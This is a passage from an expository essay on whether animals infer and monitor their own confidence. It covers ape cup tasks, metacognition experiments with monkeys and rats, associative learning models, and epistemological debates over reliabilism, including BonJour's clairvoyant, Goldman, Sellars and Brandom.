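Smithies is less troubled by inferences that just happen. You may go to bed wondering whether a friend will cancel tomorrow's bike ride because of the forecast, and wake up knowing that he will. You still worked it out from what you knew about the weather and your friend. Smithies also says that when a toddler hears the front door and calls "Dada!", or a dog hears it and fetches a ball, they can know by inference who is there. Toddlers and dogs plainly act for reasons even though we don't blame them for their actions, so the fact that we don't blame them for bad reasoning doesn't show that they can't infer.

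The taking condition doesn't fully deal with the gloomy man either. Smithies imagines that the man mistakenly takes his own fun as evidence that the world is full of suffering, and that this combination of thoughts causes him, by mere association, to believe he is King of Spain. He hasn't inferred that he is a king. But the same combination could also cause him, by mere association, to believe that the world is full of suffering. He would then have the premise, the taking and the conclusion without having made an inference. Whether he has made one depends on how his thoughts cause one another, and neither side has a full account of that.

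The philosopher Hilary Kornblith looks for the difference between reasoning and association in how flexibly a creature responds to evidence. Boghossian quotes his contrast between a frog and a piping plover. The frog swallows a metal pellet rolled past it as if it were a fly, and will do so again and again. The plover pretends to have a broken wing to lure predators from its nest, but stops doing this for a particular animal that has proved harmless. Kornblith counts this as reasoning because the bird combines what it sees with what it has stored about the past. His account avoids the regress because the plover needs no view about whether its evidence is good. Boghossian objects that the gloomy man's thoughts also interact because of their content, and he is right that this alone isn't enough for reasoning. Flexibility isn't enough either, since the Rescorla–Wagner chicken also stops expecting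 food when the feedings stop, and its expectation is a standard example of association.

Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum (2017), in *Inferential Transitions*, offer a better test. If you learned that bananas are red and that all the yellow ones you have seen were part of a prank, you would stop concluding that a thing is yellow because it is a banana. An association between bananas and yellow would remain, and would fade only if you kept meeting one without the other. By this test the chicken has an association, because under the rule only missed feedings can lower its expectation.

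Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum hold that the basic rules of inference are part of how the mind is built. A mind with such a rule moves from "P" and "if P then Q" to "Q" unless something interferes, such as a lapse of memory or a blow to the head. It doesn't need to represent the rule, just as a pocket calculator adds without storing a statement about addition. If the Tortoise had had a mind of this kind, it would have gone from A, B and C to Z, and Achilles would not have needed to write down D.

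In one experiment, people read a sentence of the form "if p then q" for two and a half seconds. The experimenters then flashed "p" for a twentieth of a second, masked so that nobody was aware of it, and this made "q" easier to process. Flashing "q" did not make "p" easier to process, though it might have if people had merely associated the two. This is good evidence that people can make at least one simple kind of inference without deciding to.

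Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum accept that the step from premises to conclusion is not a deliberate act. People choose what to think about and how hard to concentrate, but someone who has both premises clearly in mind can hardly decide not to draw the conclusion. They imagine a logician who rejects the rule of inference on theoretical grounds but whose mind follows it anyway. She makes the same transition as everyone else but wouldn't endorse it with a "therefore". Boghossian objected that a similar view makes people responsible for keeping a belief but not for the reasoning that produced it. That seems about right for automatic steps, since we blame an accountant for not checking a sum but not for the wrong figure that came to mind.

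Boghossian allows that transitions of Kornblith's kind may explain what we call inference in animals and machines, and denies only that they are inference in the sense that matters for judging how rational someone is. So both sides accept that a creature can get from evidence to a correct expectation without any view about whether the evidence is good.

### Apes and the empty cup

To find out whether animals do more than associate, experimenters need a problem that an animal can solve at the first attempt, before an association can form. Call (2004), in *Inferences about the location of food in the great apes*, tested 30 apes: twelve chimpanzees, eight gorillas, six orangutans and four bonobos. He hid food in one of two cups. In some trials he then let the ape look inside a cup, and in others he shook a cup, which rattled if it held the food.

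The apes chose correctly when they saw or heard the food. As a group, they also chose correctly when Call showed them only the empty cup or shook only that cup, although they had seen and heard nothing in the cup they picked. A person might reason that the food is in one cup or the other, it isn't in this one, and so it must be in that one.

An ape might get the same result by liking noisy cups, by avoiding any cup that someone shakes in silence, or by learning during the study what a rattle meant. Call ran control tests for each of these and found none of them. He concluded that the apes understood that the food caused the noise. But an ape might more simply avoid a cup it has seen to be empty and take what is left. *The "avoid the empty cup" hypothesis does not explain great apes* (2022) describes tests of this with three cups. Apes still preferred the cup with the food when they had not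 seen that one of the other two was empty. In a second experiment, the experimenter showed the apes what was in the middle cup and then removed that cup. Its contents still affected how strongly the apes preferred the cup that had been behind a barrier during the hiding, even though they no longer had a middle cup to avoid. The apes evidently had expectations about where the food was.

It is less clear whether they reasoned by logic. An ape might guess that the food is in the left cup, see that it isn't and guess again, without ever having thought "left or right". Melis (2026), in *The Study of Inference in Philosophy and Comparative Psychology*, discusses experiments in which Engelmann and colleagues tried to settle this. Their chimpanzees chose correctly in 95% of trials with two cups. The experimenters then hid one piece of apple in cup A and another in either B or C. Cup A was certain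 to contain food, and each of the others had an even chance. But the chimpanzees chose A only 51% of the time, about as often as if they had picked a side at random.

Engelmann and colleagues took this as a reason to doubt that chimpanzees use logic even with two cups. Melis thinks they concluded this too quickly. With three cups there is no empty one to rule out, and the animal has to compare a certainty with an even chance, which apes find difficult in other experiments too. People who fail a university logic exam can still make simple deductions. His objection weakens the evidence against logical reasoning in apes but provides no evidence for it, and he agrees that the two-cup task alone can't show whether they use logic.

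### Taking without a belief

Melis draws a more modest conclusion from the two-cup task. An ape that expects food in one cup stops expecting it there when it sees that the cup is empty. Davidson's man with the empty pocket must think that his earlier belief was false to be surprised, but the ape need only change its mind about the cup. In Melis's view, the ape aims at an accurate picture of the world without being able to think about accuracy.

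Melis uses this to rescue a version of the taking condition. He agrees with the philosopher Eric Marcus that swapping the belief "these premises support this conclusion" for an intuition with the same content doesn't help. If a step is legitimate only when some attitude justifies it, that attitude needs its own justification. So Melis looks for a way to take premises to support a conclusion without having an attitude toward any statement that they do.

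Part of his answer is a set of dispositions that an observer can test. He adapts an example about Sam, who hears that Barcelona won and concludes that Real Madrid lost. Her evidence is good, because the two teams were playing each other. But Sam dislikes Real Madrid so much that she would have concluded the same from almost anything. A thinker who responds to the premises would not draw the conclusion from random premises, and would give it up if she lost her reason for it. The apes that changed their choice according to what had been in the removed cup do better on this test than Sam.

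The other part concerns how the step seems to the thinker. Following a suggestion by the philosopher Nicholas Shea, Melis proposes that a feeling of being right or wrong can accompany a step from premises to conclusion, and that a thinker goes ahead when the feeling of being right is strong and hesitates when it is weak. The feeling isn't a claim that the premises support the conclusion, so it adds no premise to Achilles' notebook. It is a confidence signal that can mislead. In studies Melis cites, people's feelings of rightness tracked how plausible a conclusion was more closely than whether it followed from the premises.

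The proposal escapes the regress and gives the thinker a role in the inference, since she can hold back when a step feels wrong. But it doesn't clearly exclude the gloomy man, whose thoughts about suffering might feel entirely right to him. The cup experiments don't show that apes have such feelings, because Call recorded which cup they chose and not how sure they were.

Melis also suggests how a creature might get from these feelings to an idea of good evidence. It could notice that certain steps keep coming with a strong feeling of rightness and keep turning out well, and begin to wonder what they have in common. It would need to remember how its earlier conclusions had turned out, and the learning rule that describes the chicken includes no such memory.

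## Monkeys and rats that decline a test they would fail

A student can skip an exam question she is unsure of. If she would have got most of the skipped questions wrong, she has a useful confidence signal. Psychologists have offered animals the same choice, and computer scientists now offer it to language models. Call's apes had to pick a cup every time, so they could not skip a trial.

Robert Hampton published the best-known experiment of this kind in 2001, and later compared it with others in *Multiple demonstrations of metacognition in nonhumans* (metacognition is the monitoring and control of one's own mental processes). His rhesus monkeys saw a picture on a touch screen and, after a delay, had to pick it out from four. A correct choice earned a favourite food. On some trials a monkey could decline the test before the four pictures appeared and get a guaranteed but less preferred food.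 On the others it had to take the test.

Suppose a monkey remembers the picture on 60% of trials and guesses on the rest, with a one-in-four chance of being right. If it has to take every test, it will be right 70% of the time. If it declines 40% of the tests at random, it will still be right on 70% of those it takes. But if it declines the 40% on which it has forgotten the picture, it will be right on all the others. Higher accuracy on chosen tests than on forced ones therefore suggests that the animal declines the tests it would probably fail.

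Hampton's monkeys were more accurate on tests they chose to take than on tests they could not decline. *Comparative Approaches to Metacognition* (Crystal, 2019) shows one monkey's results, in which the difference was greatest after long delays, when the picture was hardest to remember. Hampton also ran trials with no picture to remember, and the monkeys declined nearly all the tests that followed. They did this from the first session, before they could have learned that they did badly on such tests.

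Allison Foote and Jonathon Crystal adapted the experiment for rats in 2007. A rat heard a burst of noise lasting between 2 and 8 seconds and had to press one lever if it was short (up to 3.62 seconds) and another if it was long (4.42 seconds or more). Before the levers appeared, the rat could poke its nose into one hole to take the test or another to decline it, except on about a third of trials, when it had to take the test. A correct press earned six food pellets, a wrong one earned nothing, and declining earned three.

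The rats declined more often when the noise was near the middle of the range, where short and long are hard to tell apart. Their accuracy also fell towards the middle, and more so on forced tests than on chosen ones. But a rat with no idea of the answer guesses right half the time, so guessing earns three pellets on average, the same as declining. A rat that didn't mind gambling would therefore have had no reason to decline, even if it knew exactly how unsure it was.

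### Neurons that vary with confidence

Kepecs, Uchida and colleagues (2008), in *Neural correlates, computation and behavioural impact of decision confidence*, looked for a confidence signal in the brains of rats. The rats smelled a mixture of two odours and went to one side or the other depending on which was stronger, which was hard to judge when the mixture was nearly equal. In one version of the task the reward was delayed, and a rat could either wait for it or abandon the trial and start again, as *Behavioural Correlate of Choice Confidence in a Discrete Trial Paradigm* explains.

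These rats couldn't decline the test in advance, so there were no chosen and forced tests to compare. The useful comparison is between right and wrong answers to the same mixture. Suppose a rat's impression of a mixture varies randomly around the truth, and its confidence is the distance between that impression and the point where the two odours are equal. If we measure distances in standard deviations of the random variation, the averages are:

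| Mixture | Correct answers | Confidence when right | Confidence when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard (0.5 from the equal point) | 69% | 1.01 | 0.64 |
| Easy (2 from the equal point) | 98% | 2.06 | 0.37 |

As the mixtures get easier, the rat becomes more confident when it is right and less confident when it is wrong. It gets an easy mixture wrong only when its impression of the mixture is far off, and even then the impression usually falls just on the wrong side of the boundary.

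Kepecs and colleagues found that many neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex, a region at the front of the brain, followed this pattern in their firing. The rats' willingness to wait also increased with confidence. They waited longer after right answers than after wrong answers to the same smell, which they would not have done if they had merely learned that some smells seldom lead to food. Lak, Costa and colleagues, in *Orbitofrontal cortex is required for optimal waiting based on decision confidence*, later shut down this region in rats. The rats still judged the smells as accurately as before, but their waiting times no longer properly reflected their confidence.

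This is strong evidence of a confidence signal that affects behaviour. But the calculation is simple, and a rat could do it without representing itself as something that makes judgements. The weather station with two pressure sensors does something similar.

### Declining without knowing that one is unsure

Animals might also learn to decline a test the way the chicken learns to expect food. In the first experiment of this kind, published in 1995, a dolphin pressed one paddle when it heard a tone of 2,100 hertz and another when it heard a lower one. A third paddle let it swap the trial for an easy one. The dolphin pressed this paddle most often for tones close to 2,100 hertz, which it tended to get wrong.

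Hampton points out that the animal could have used the third paddle to decline difficult tones without any sense of being unsure. It may have learned that tones in a certain range seldom earned a reward, and that the third paddle was the best response to them. It may have used its own hesitation as a cue, since animals often waver when they don't know how to respond. Or it may have pressed the third paddle because a difficult tone produced no strong tendency to press either of the others.

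J. David Smith, who had led the dolphin study, and his colleagues turned the last idea into a mathematical model in 2008. They assumed that rewarding an animal for declining gives that response the same low strength for every stimulus. In the model, the other responses weaken exponentially as the stimuli get harder, and the animal makes whichever response is strongest.

Suppose we number Foote and Crystal's eight noises from 1 (shortest) to 8 (longest). Suppose also that the response "short" has a strength of 1 at step 1 and loses 30% of its strength with each further step, that "long" does the same from step 8 downwards, and that declining always has a strength of 0.4. The rat will then press "short" if a noise seems to be at steps 1 to 3, press "long" at steps 6 to 8 and decline at steps 4 and 5. If it has to take the test at step 4 or 5, it will press the lever for the nearer end of the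 range.

The same noise won't always seem equally long. Suppose it seems to be at its true step 30% of the time. It seems one step too short 25% of the time, one step too long 25% of the time, and two steps off in each direction 10% of the time. The model then gives these results for an easy noise at step 2 and a hard one at step 4:

| Noise | Declined when allowed | Correct on forced tests | Correct on chosen tests |
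|---|---|---|---|
| 2.44 seconds (easy) | 10% | 100% | 100% |
| 3.62 seconds (hard) | 55% | 65% | 78% |

The imaginary rat declines hard tests and does better on the ones it chooses to take. Foote and Crystal had treated the same two results in real rats as evidence that rats know when they don't know. Crystal now accepts that the data don't require this conclusion, because models of this sort can produce the same results.

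The imaginary rat still has a confidence signal, because the strength of its leading lever response varies with its chance of being right. It declines the test when that strength is too low. In the model, the rat does not also need a state that represents it as unsure. The associative objection is therefore much stronger against the claim that rats know they are unsure than against the claim that their behaviour depends on how likely they are to be right.

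Hampton separates public from private ways of judging what one knows. If a friend asks whether you could answer his six-year-old's question about psychology, he can judge your chances about as well as you can, from your training and the child's age. But if he asks whether you remember the title of a particular book, only you can find out, by trying to remember it. The dolphin could have relied on the pitch of the tone, which anyone nearby could hear. To show that an animal uses private information, experimenters have to rule out public cues like this.

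### What better designs rule out

An animal that must decide whether to take a test before seeing it can't use its hesitation over the answers as a cue, and the possible answers can't compete directly with the option to decline. If it also declines appropriately when the pictures or the task change, it can't be relying only on what it has learned about particular stimuli. Hampton's experiment had both features. Foote and Crystal's rats decided before the levers appeared, but nobody tested them with new sounds, so they may just have learned to decline after sounds of intermediate length.

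Nate Kornell and colleagues had monkeys answer a question and then bet a large or small number of tokens, which they could later exchange for food, before finding out whether they were right. The monkeys tended to bet more after correct answers, and still did so when the experimenters switched from a test of perception to a test of memory. But they also answered more slowly when they were wrong, and could have learned to bet less after a slow answer.

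In another design, apes and monkeys could look inside tubes before choosing the one with food in it. They looked more often when they hadn't seen where the food went. Hampton judged how well each of the simpler explanations could account for these experiments:

| Experiment | Learned response to the stimulus | Hesitation as a cue | Competing responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dolphin and tones | Possible | Possible | Possible |
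| Foote and Crystal's rats | Possible | Unlikely | Ruled out |
| Hampton's monkeys | Ruled out | Unlikely | Ruled out |
| Monkeys that bet | Ruled out | Possible | Ruled out |
| Apes and monkeys with tubes | Unlikely | Unlikely | Possible |

No single experiment conclusively rules out every explanation except private monitoring, though Hampton's comes closest. Together, the experiments make it harder to explain the animals' behaviour by any one public cue, but an animal could still use different cues in different experiments.

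Crystal finds Hampton's experiment less convincing. He argues that Smith's model can explain it if the monkey's tendency to take a test depends on the strength of its memory, which fades with time. The monkey would decline when that tendency is weaker than its tendency to decline, which stays constant. This would also explain why monkeys decline after long delays and when they have seen no picture.

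Crystal's and Hampton's accounts are closer here than they seem. Even in Crystal's version, whether the monkey declines depends on the state of its memory, which nobody could see by watching the screen. Hampton's simplest version of introspection is a signal that a memory is present, with no information about its contents. It is hard to see how anyone could tell the two accounts apart from the monkeys' choices alone.

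Experimenters have also tried to prevent animals from learning which responses bring rewards. In *Beyond stimulus cues and reinforcement signals* (2010), monkeys completed a block of trials before learning how they had done, so they couldn't match each reward to a response. They still declined the hardest trials. In *Metacognitive Monkeys or Associative Animals?* (2012), Le Pelley replied with a simple model of learning from reward that reproduced this behaviour. Delayed feedback makes such learning harder but doesn't rule it out.

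Subias, Katsu and Yamada (2024), in *Metacognition in nonhuman primates*, report a consensus that great apes and some macaques can monitor and control some of their mental processes, while the evidence on capuchin monkeys remains unclear. They also describe a test of whether competing responses explain the results with tubes. If competing responses do explain them, better food should make an ape grab a tube sooner and look less. Apes instead looked more when the food was better, even when they had seen where it was. Subias and colleagues caution that apes may simply enjoy looking at good food.

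Crystal had warned in 2019 that declaring a consensus would not settle the dispute. He wants researchers to build explicit models of metacognition and find experiments in which these predict something that simpler models do not. Studies of the brain may also help. Subias and colleagues describe experiments in which interfering with part of the frontal cortex separated monkeys' judgements about their memory or perception from the memory or perception itself. The monkeys could have the information but behave as if they lacked it. This is hard to explain if the strength of a memory directly determines whether a monkey takes the test, and suggests that the brain assesses the memory in a separate step.

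The evidence for rats is weaker. In *Play It Again*, Foote (2010) let rats hear a noise again before classifying it. She reasoned that if rats ask for a repeat when they are doing badly, they should classify hard noises less accurately after repeats they choose than after repeats they have to hear. She found this, and her simulation of the simpler model did not predict it. But when she and Crystal published the experiment in 2012, they judged the overall results mixed and no longer concluded that rats have metacognition.

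Other experiments have tested whether rats look for information they lack. In *Rats adaptively seek information to accommodate a lack of information*, rats looked behind them much more often in a task that required it than in one that didn't. The four rats in *Rats did not show evidence of prospective information-seeking* showed no such tendency to search when it was useful, though four is too few to say much about rats in general.

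### A record of recent surprises

Pearce and Hall's rule would give the chicken a record of its recent surprises as well as its expectation *V*. In a common later version, each signal has its own level of attention, *A*, which changes after every outcome:

*A*(new) = *γ*|*λ* − *V*| + (1 − *γ*)*A*(old).

Here |*λ* − *V*| is the size of the gap between outcome and expectation, whether the outcome was better or worse than expected. *γ* is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much the latest surprise counts compared with earlier ones.

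*A* falls towards 0 in the yard where food always follows the farmer and in the yard where it never does, because the gap disappears in both. In the yard where food comes at random on half the mornings, *A* stays around 0.5. So *A*, unlike *V*, measures how well the chicken can predict what follows the farmer.

Many researchers combine the two rules by using *A* as the learning rate. Suppose that *γ* is 0.3 and the food stops after years without a miss, when *V* is almost 1 and *A* almost 0:

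| Morning without food | Attention before | Expectation after | Attention after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.51 |
| 3 | 0.51 | 0.34 | 0.57 |

The first miss hardly changes the chicken's expectation, because the chicken had stopped paying attention to a signal that never surprised it. The miss makes it pay more attention, so it learns faster from the second and third misses. In 1979 Hall and Pearce found a similar slow start in rats. Rats that had already learned that a tone meant a weak shock were slower to learn that it now meant a strong one than rats that had never heard the tone.

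*A* is a stored record of how well the animal has recently predicted what follows one signal, but it isn't a belief in the animal's own reliability. A chicken with a high *A* for the farmer learns faster but is no more cautious about its expectation of food. A high *A* also doesn't show whether the farmer is unpredictable or the chicken learns badly, because either would produce large gaps.

If *A* also made the animal hold back or look for more information, it would be a confidence signal. Even then, *A* couldn't fully explain Hampton's results, because he used new pictures every day, and a new picture has no record of surprises.

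### What a feeling of reliability can do

The philosopher Joëlle Proust distinguishes two forms of metacognition. Analytic metacognition is thinking about one's own mental states, and it requires concepts such as memory, belief or accuracy. A student uses it when she thinks, "I always mix up these two dates, so I should look them up." Procedural metacognition is monitoring and adjusting a mental process without such concepts. A man who can't recall an actor's name keeps trying if he feels that he knows it, but otherwise he may give up or try another way of finding it.

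A monkey could therefore monitor its memory without any idea of what a memory is. Subias and colleagues describe a more sceptical view, defended by Peter Carruthers and others, that an animal facing a hard test may just feel anxious or weigh the risk. The monkey's ignorance would cause the anxiety, but it wouldn't know that it was ignorant. This objection is fair if we are asking whether the monkey knows something about itself, but it matters less if we only want to know whether the monkey can avoid mistakes, because anxiety that rises with the chance of error could help it do so.

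Shea, in *Metacognition of Inferential Transitions*, applies Proust's idea to reasoning, and Melis drew on this proposal in his account of inference. Consider two inferences about cards:

- If the card is green at the top, it is red at the bottom. It is green at the top. So it is red at the bottom.
- If the card is blue at the top, it is yellow at the bottom. It is not yellow at the bottom. So it is not blue at the top.

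Both are valid, but most people find the first easier. Shea suggests that the first comes with a stronger feeling of reliability. The feeling is about the step from premises to conclusion, so a person can have it even if the conclusion seems implausible. He offers this feeling as a less demanding alternative to Boghossian's taking condition.

The evidence for this feeling is indirect. Most of the experiments Shea cites measured people's confidence in a conclusion, not in the step that led to it. But people are generally more confident in conclusions that follow from the premises, as they would be if the steps felt reliable.

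Shea thinks experience adjusts the feeling. A way of reasoning may begin to feel less reliable if it leads to contradictions or failed plans, or if other people object to it. For example, many students happily reason, "If wood is less dense than water, it floats. Wood floats. So wood is less dense than water." The conclusion is true but doesn't follow, since wood might float for another reason. After a logic course, the same reasoning may make them uneasy even when they have no time to remember why.

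The feeling can therefore help a thinker decide when to stop and check. In experiments, people think for longer about a problem when their first answer feels less right. Feeling less confident about what they have seen also makes them more willing to pay for further information. The feeling doesn't restart Carroll's regress, because as long as it is roughly accurate, it can help people reason well even if they never check its accuracy.

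But in Shea's account, different inferences can produce exactly the same feeling, so the feeling can't explain what makes each of them good. It also depends heavily on how easily an answer comes to mind. Suppose a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people immediately answer that the ball costs 10 cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the two together $1.20. The correct answer is 5 cents. The wrong answer comes so easily that people often see no reason to check it.

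The feeling also gives little warning of where a familiar way of reasoning will fail. Most people see nothing wrong with the rule that for any description there is a set containing exactly the things that fit it. The rule works for teaspoons and prime numbers, but it fails for "sets that are not members of themselves", because the set of all such sets would be a member of itself if and only if it were not. Someone who had used the rule for years without trouble would feel strongly that it was reliable, and that feeling would not warn them about this case.

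Shea argues that the feeling nevertheless represents something, roughly "this transition is reliable". If he is right, an animal could represent the reliability of a step in its thinking without having the concept of reliability. This comes close to a belief in its own reliability, but the feeling has no parts that the animal could combine with other information. A student who knows that multiple-choice tests often include tempting wrong answers can treat an easy answer as a reason to look again. This requires thinking about the test and about how far to trust her feeling, which is analytic metacognition.

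## The clairvoyant who is right without knowing why

In *Externalist Theories of Empirical Knowledge* (1980), the American philosopher Laurence BonJour imagined Norman, a clairvoyant who is always right about certain subjects. Hampton's monkeys seem to have some sense of when they are likely to be right, but Norman has no evidence that he is reliable. He has no reason to believe or to doubt that clairvoyance exists, or that he has it. One day his clairvoyance leads him to believe, correctly, that the President is in New York City, though he has heard nothing about the President's movements. Does he know that the President is there?

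BonJour thinks Norman lacks knowledge. Hauptli's *Supplement to Lectures on BonJour's Structure of Empirical Knowledge* (2013) describes three other clairvoyants whom BonJour discusses first. Samantha believes that the President is in New York despite evidence that he is somewhere else. Casper has tested his power many times without ever confirming it. Maud's friends have given her massive evidence that nobody has such a power. All three ignore reasons to doubt their beliefs. Norman has no such reasons, so if he lacks knowledge too, it must be because he has nothing in favour of his belief.

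The philosopher Keith Lehrer invented a similar case without anything paranormal. A surgeon secretly implants a device in the head of a man called Truetemp. It measures the temperature accurately and causes him to have correct thoughts about it. Truetemp is slightly puzzled that he thinks about the temperature so much, but he accepts these thoughts and never looks at a thermometer. One day he thinks it is 104 degrees, and it is. Lehrer denied that Truetemp knows this. He used the case against externalism, the view that what justifies a belief or makes it knowledge can be something the believer is unaware of. Mattey (2002), in *Externalism and the Truth Connection*, calls externalist theories serious rivals to Lehrer's own.

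Hatcheries employ chick sexers to separate male from female chicks soon after hatching. In the story philosophers tell, an experienced sexer is nearly always right but can't say what she goes by. Real sexers know to look at a small bump inside the chick's vent. In 1987 the psychologists Irving Biederman and Margaret Shiffrar found that novices who had read a short description of the bump's shape could judge photographs about as well as professionals. Unlike Norman and Truetemp, even the sexer in the story has had her work checked by her employer and knows that she is good at it.

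| Case | What produces the belief | What the person knows about it |
|---|---|---|
| Norman | A power that most readers think impossible | Nothing for or against it |
| Truetemp | An implant that could exist | Nothing, though he could easily check a thermometer |
| Chick sexer in the story | A trained ability | That she is usually right, but not how she does it |

### Goldman's reliabilism

*What Is Justified Belief?* (Goldman 1979) gives the best-known defence of the view that Norman could be justified. Goldman argued that bad ways of forming beliefs, such as wishful thinking, guesswork and hasty generalisation, share a tendency to produce error, while perception, memory and careful reasoning mostly produce true beliefs. He concluded that whether a belief is justified depends on the reliability of the process that produced it. For example, your belief that an animal is a mountain goat is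 better justified if you see it from thirty yards than if you glimpse it far away, because people make fewer mistakes at close range.

Even a valid argument can lead from a false premise to a false conclusion, so Goldman treats reasoning separately. He requires that a way of reasoning produce mostly true beliefs when it starts from true ones, and that the starting beliefs themselves be justified.

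None of this requires the believer to think about how she forms her beliefs. Goldman considered adding that she must also believe that a reliable process produced her belief, and that this second belief must itself be reliably produced. He rejected this because it would wrongly exclude animals and young children, who have no beliefs about where their beliefs come from. He also saw no reason why the second belief should help. If the reliability of the process isn't enough to justify the first belief, it is hard to see why it would be enough to justify the second. The same reasoning would then call for a third belief, and so on, as in Lewis Carroll's dialogue between Achilles and the Tortoise.

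A justified belief counts as knowledge only if it is also true, and not by luck. A toddler who sees a dog and believes that one is in front of her can meet all these conditions. So can Russell's chicken, if it has beliefs at all. It forms its expectation of food in a way that is right on 1,000 mornings out of 1,001, so on nearly all of them it knows that food is coming. On the last morning its belief is false but still justified by Goldman's standard.

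Oliveira reports in *Externalism About Knowledge* that philosophers now discuss this original form of reliabilism less than some of its successors. Most of these still hold that knowledge requires a reliable connection between belief and truth. One requires that the person could not easily have been wrong in a similar case. Norman meets this requirement too, since his power is completely reliable.

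### Is Norman being irrational?

BonJour objects that Norman's belief is irrational from Norman's own standpoint, because as far as Norman can tell, it is no better than a hunch. BonJour thinks we have a duty to examine our beliefs critically, and not to believe things that, as far as we know, we have no reliable way of finding out. On this view, Norman shouldn't believe that the President is in New York, whether or not he thinks he is clairvoyant. If he thinks he is, he has no reason to think so, and if he doesn't, he has no idea why he believes the President is there.

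BonJour supports the objection with a bet. Suppose that, besides his clairvoyant belief about where the President is, Norman believes on ordinary evidence that the Attorney General is in Chicago. BonJour says that if Norman had to bet on one of these beliefs, it would be rational to choose the one about the Attorney General. BonJour is right about what Norman should do. But someone who had secretly checked Norman's record as a clairvoyant would bet on the belief about the President, so the example doesn't settle whether we should judge that belief by Norman's information or by that person's.

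Reliabilists can agree that a person should not ignore evidence against her own reliability. In Goldman's example, Jones's parents tell him that he had amnesia at the age of seven and that his memories of that time are false. They have made this up, and his memories are accurate. But Jones has every reason to trust his parents, and he keeps believing his memories. Goldman judged that these beliefs are not justified, so he added the condition that the believer must have no other reliable process available that would have led her to give up the belief. Jones fails this condition because he would have stopped trusting the memories if he had properly considered what his parents told him.

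This condition excludes Samantha, Casper and Maud, but not obviously Norman. According to Zalabardo's *BonJour, Externalism and the Regress Problem* (2006), Goldman at first answered that Norman has evidence against being clairvoyant, but later seemed less sure. BonJour had said explicitly that Norman has none. The condition doesn't exclude Truetemp either. He could check a thermometer, which would have confirmed his belief, but Goldman only requires people to make proper use of the evidence they have, not to gather more.

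Zalabardo suspects that readers can't fully accept BonJour's description of Norman. Most of us are convinced that clairvoyance is impossible, and this may affect our judgement even when we are supposed to set it aside. Background beliefs can also affect our judgement of examples that favour reliabilism. When Alicia sees a train approaching the platform, we readily agree that she knows it is coming, but perhaps only because we assume she has good reason to trust her eyes. Truetemp is a better test in this respect because nothing about his implant is hard to believe.

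Zalabardo also denies that Norman must be irrational. He imagines Clara, who is lost in the souk in Marrakech and convinced that her hotel is to her right. We can criticise her if she has a map and ignores it, but if she has no map and there is nobody to ask, she has done her best. Zalabardo argues that a belief can be irrational from someone's own standpoint only if she has failed, by her own standards, to do her best to find out whether it is true. Nothing in BonJour's story shows that Norman has failed to do his best.

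This answers the charge of laziness but not the whole objection, because doing your best doesn't always entitle you to a belief. A juror who has studied all the evidence and found that it favors neither side should not make up her mind. Clara has to walk in some direction and may as well turn right, but she could do so without being convinced.

In a reply to BonJour that Hauptli quotes, Robert Fogelin uses a more familiar ability, that of telling without looking that your legs are slightly apart. Receptors in your muscles and joints make this possible, but most people have never heard of them, and the theory that there are only five senses leaves them out. Yet nobody thinks it irresponsible to believe that your legs are apart. BonJour could answer that adults, unlike Norman, have a lifetime record of finding their legs where they expected. But a toddler, who has a much shorter record and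 has never thought about it, still seems to know where her feet are.

Goldman distinguishes being justified from being able to give a justification. Suppose you learned at school from a good atlas that Canberra is the capital of Australia, and have long forgotten the atlas. You may be unable to say how you know this, but you still know it. The example doesn't settle Norman's case, because you once had a good reason for your belief and he never did.

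### Sellars on knowing that one's reports are reliable

The American philosopher Wilfrid Sellars set a stricter standard in *Empiricism and the Philosophy of Mind* (1956). Suppose a woman looks at a tie in daylight and says, "This is green." Sellars held that her report expresses knowledge only if such reports reliably indicate green things in normal conditions and she knows that they do. A thermometer can meet the first requirement but not the second. He thought that when we say someone knows something, we treat her as able to justify what she says, rather than merely describing her.

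Presumably she learned that her reports are reliable by noticing that she tended to say "green" when things were green. But noticing that a leaf is green is an observation, and under Sellars's rule it is knowledge only if she already knew that her reports were reliable. If she needed still earlier observations to know that, she could never have started learning.

Sellars answered that a child's first colour reports need not be knowledge. They are responses that adults have trained and corrected. Once she understands enough about colours, light and her own reports, she can remember that a leaf she saw earlier was green and that she called it green. She now knows this about the past, although she didn't know it at the time.

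This explains how she could have started, but her evidence still comes from her own eyes and memory. If her only way to learn that her colour reports are reliable is to trust them, she comes close to bootstrapping, which critics also accuse reliabilists of permitting. She can partly avoid this if other people told her which things were green, but she still has to trust her hearing to know what they said.

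Sellars's difficulty is part of a more general one that Zalabardo traces to the ancient sceptics. If a belief needs support from another belief, which needs support in turn, the chain must go on for ever, return to where it began, or stop at a belief without support. BonJour once accepted a version of the circular chain, in which beliefs support one another as parts of a coherent system. He later thought that experience can give us a reason for a belief without the help of further beliefs. Reliabilists stop the chain at beliefs that a reliable process produced, whether or not the believer has a reason to think them true.

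### Brandom's parrot and the pottery expert

Robert Brandom, who developed Sellars's ideas, agreed that reliability isn't enough for knowledge but gave a different account of what is missing. A parrot trained to say "That's red" whenever it sees something red may be as reliable as a child who says the same words. But the child knows that red things are coloured, that a ball that is red all over isn't green, and that a red strawberry is probably ripe. She can give reasons for what she says and use it as a reason for something else. The parrot can't do any of this, so Brandom holds that it doesn't even believe the thing is red.

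Brandom doesn't require the child to believe that she is reliable, because someone else can hold that belief. If her father says, "She knows it's red," he attributes a belief to her, treats her as entitled to it, and agrees with it. He may treat her as entitled because he has seen that she is good at identifying colours.

Brandom's most persuasive example is an archaeologist who can tell Toltec from Aztec pottery by looking at it. She can't say what differences she sees, and she doesn't trust her first impressions, so she always tests a fragment with a microscope and chemicals before publishing. Her colleagues have noticed over the years that her first impressions are usually right. When the laboratory confirms one of them, they can reasonably say that she knew all along, even though she, unlike Norman, doubts her own ability.

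She therefore avoids Sellars's regress, because she doesn't need to establish her own reliability. Her colleagues do need evidence that she is reliable, but they can get it from the laboratory results rather than from her.

BonJour accepts that someone who knew about Norman's power could rely on him as we rely on a thermometer. But he thinks that only that person, not Norman, would have a reason to believe that the President is in New York. For Brandom, saying that Norman knows is largely a matter of treating him as a source one can rely on. They disagree about what the word "know" is for. We use it to judge how well people manage their own beliefs, as a teacher does when marking a proof, and also to tell one another whom to believe, which is mainly what matters to someone choosing an adviser.

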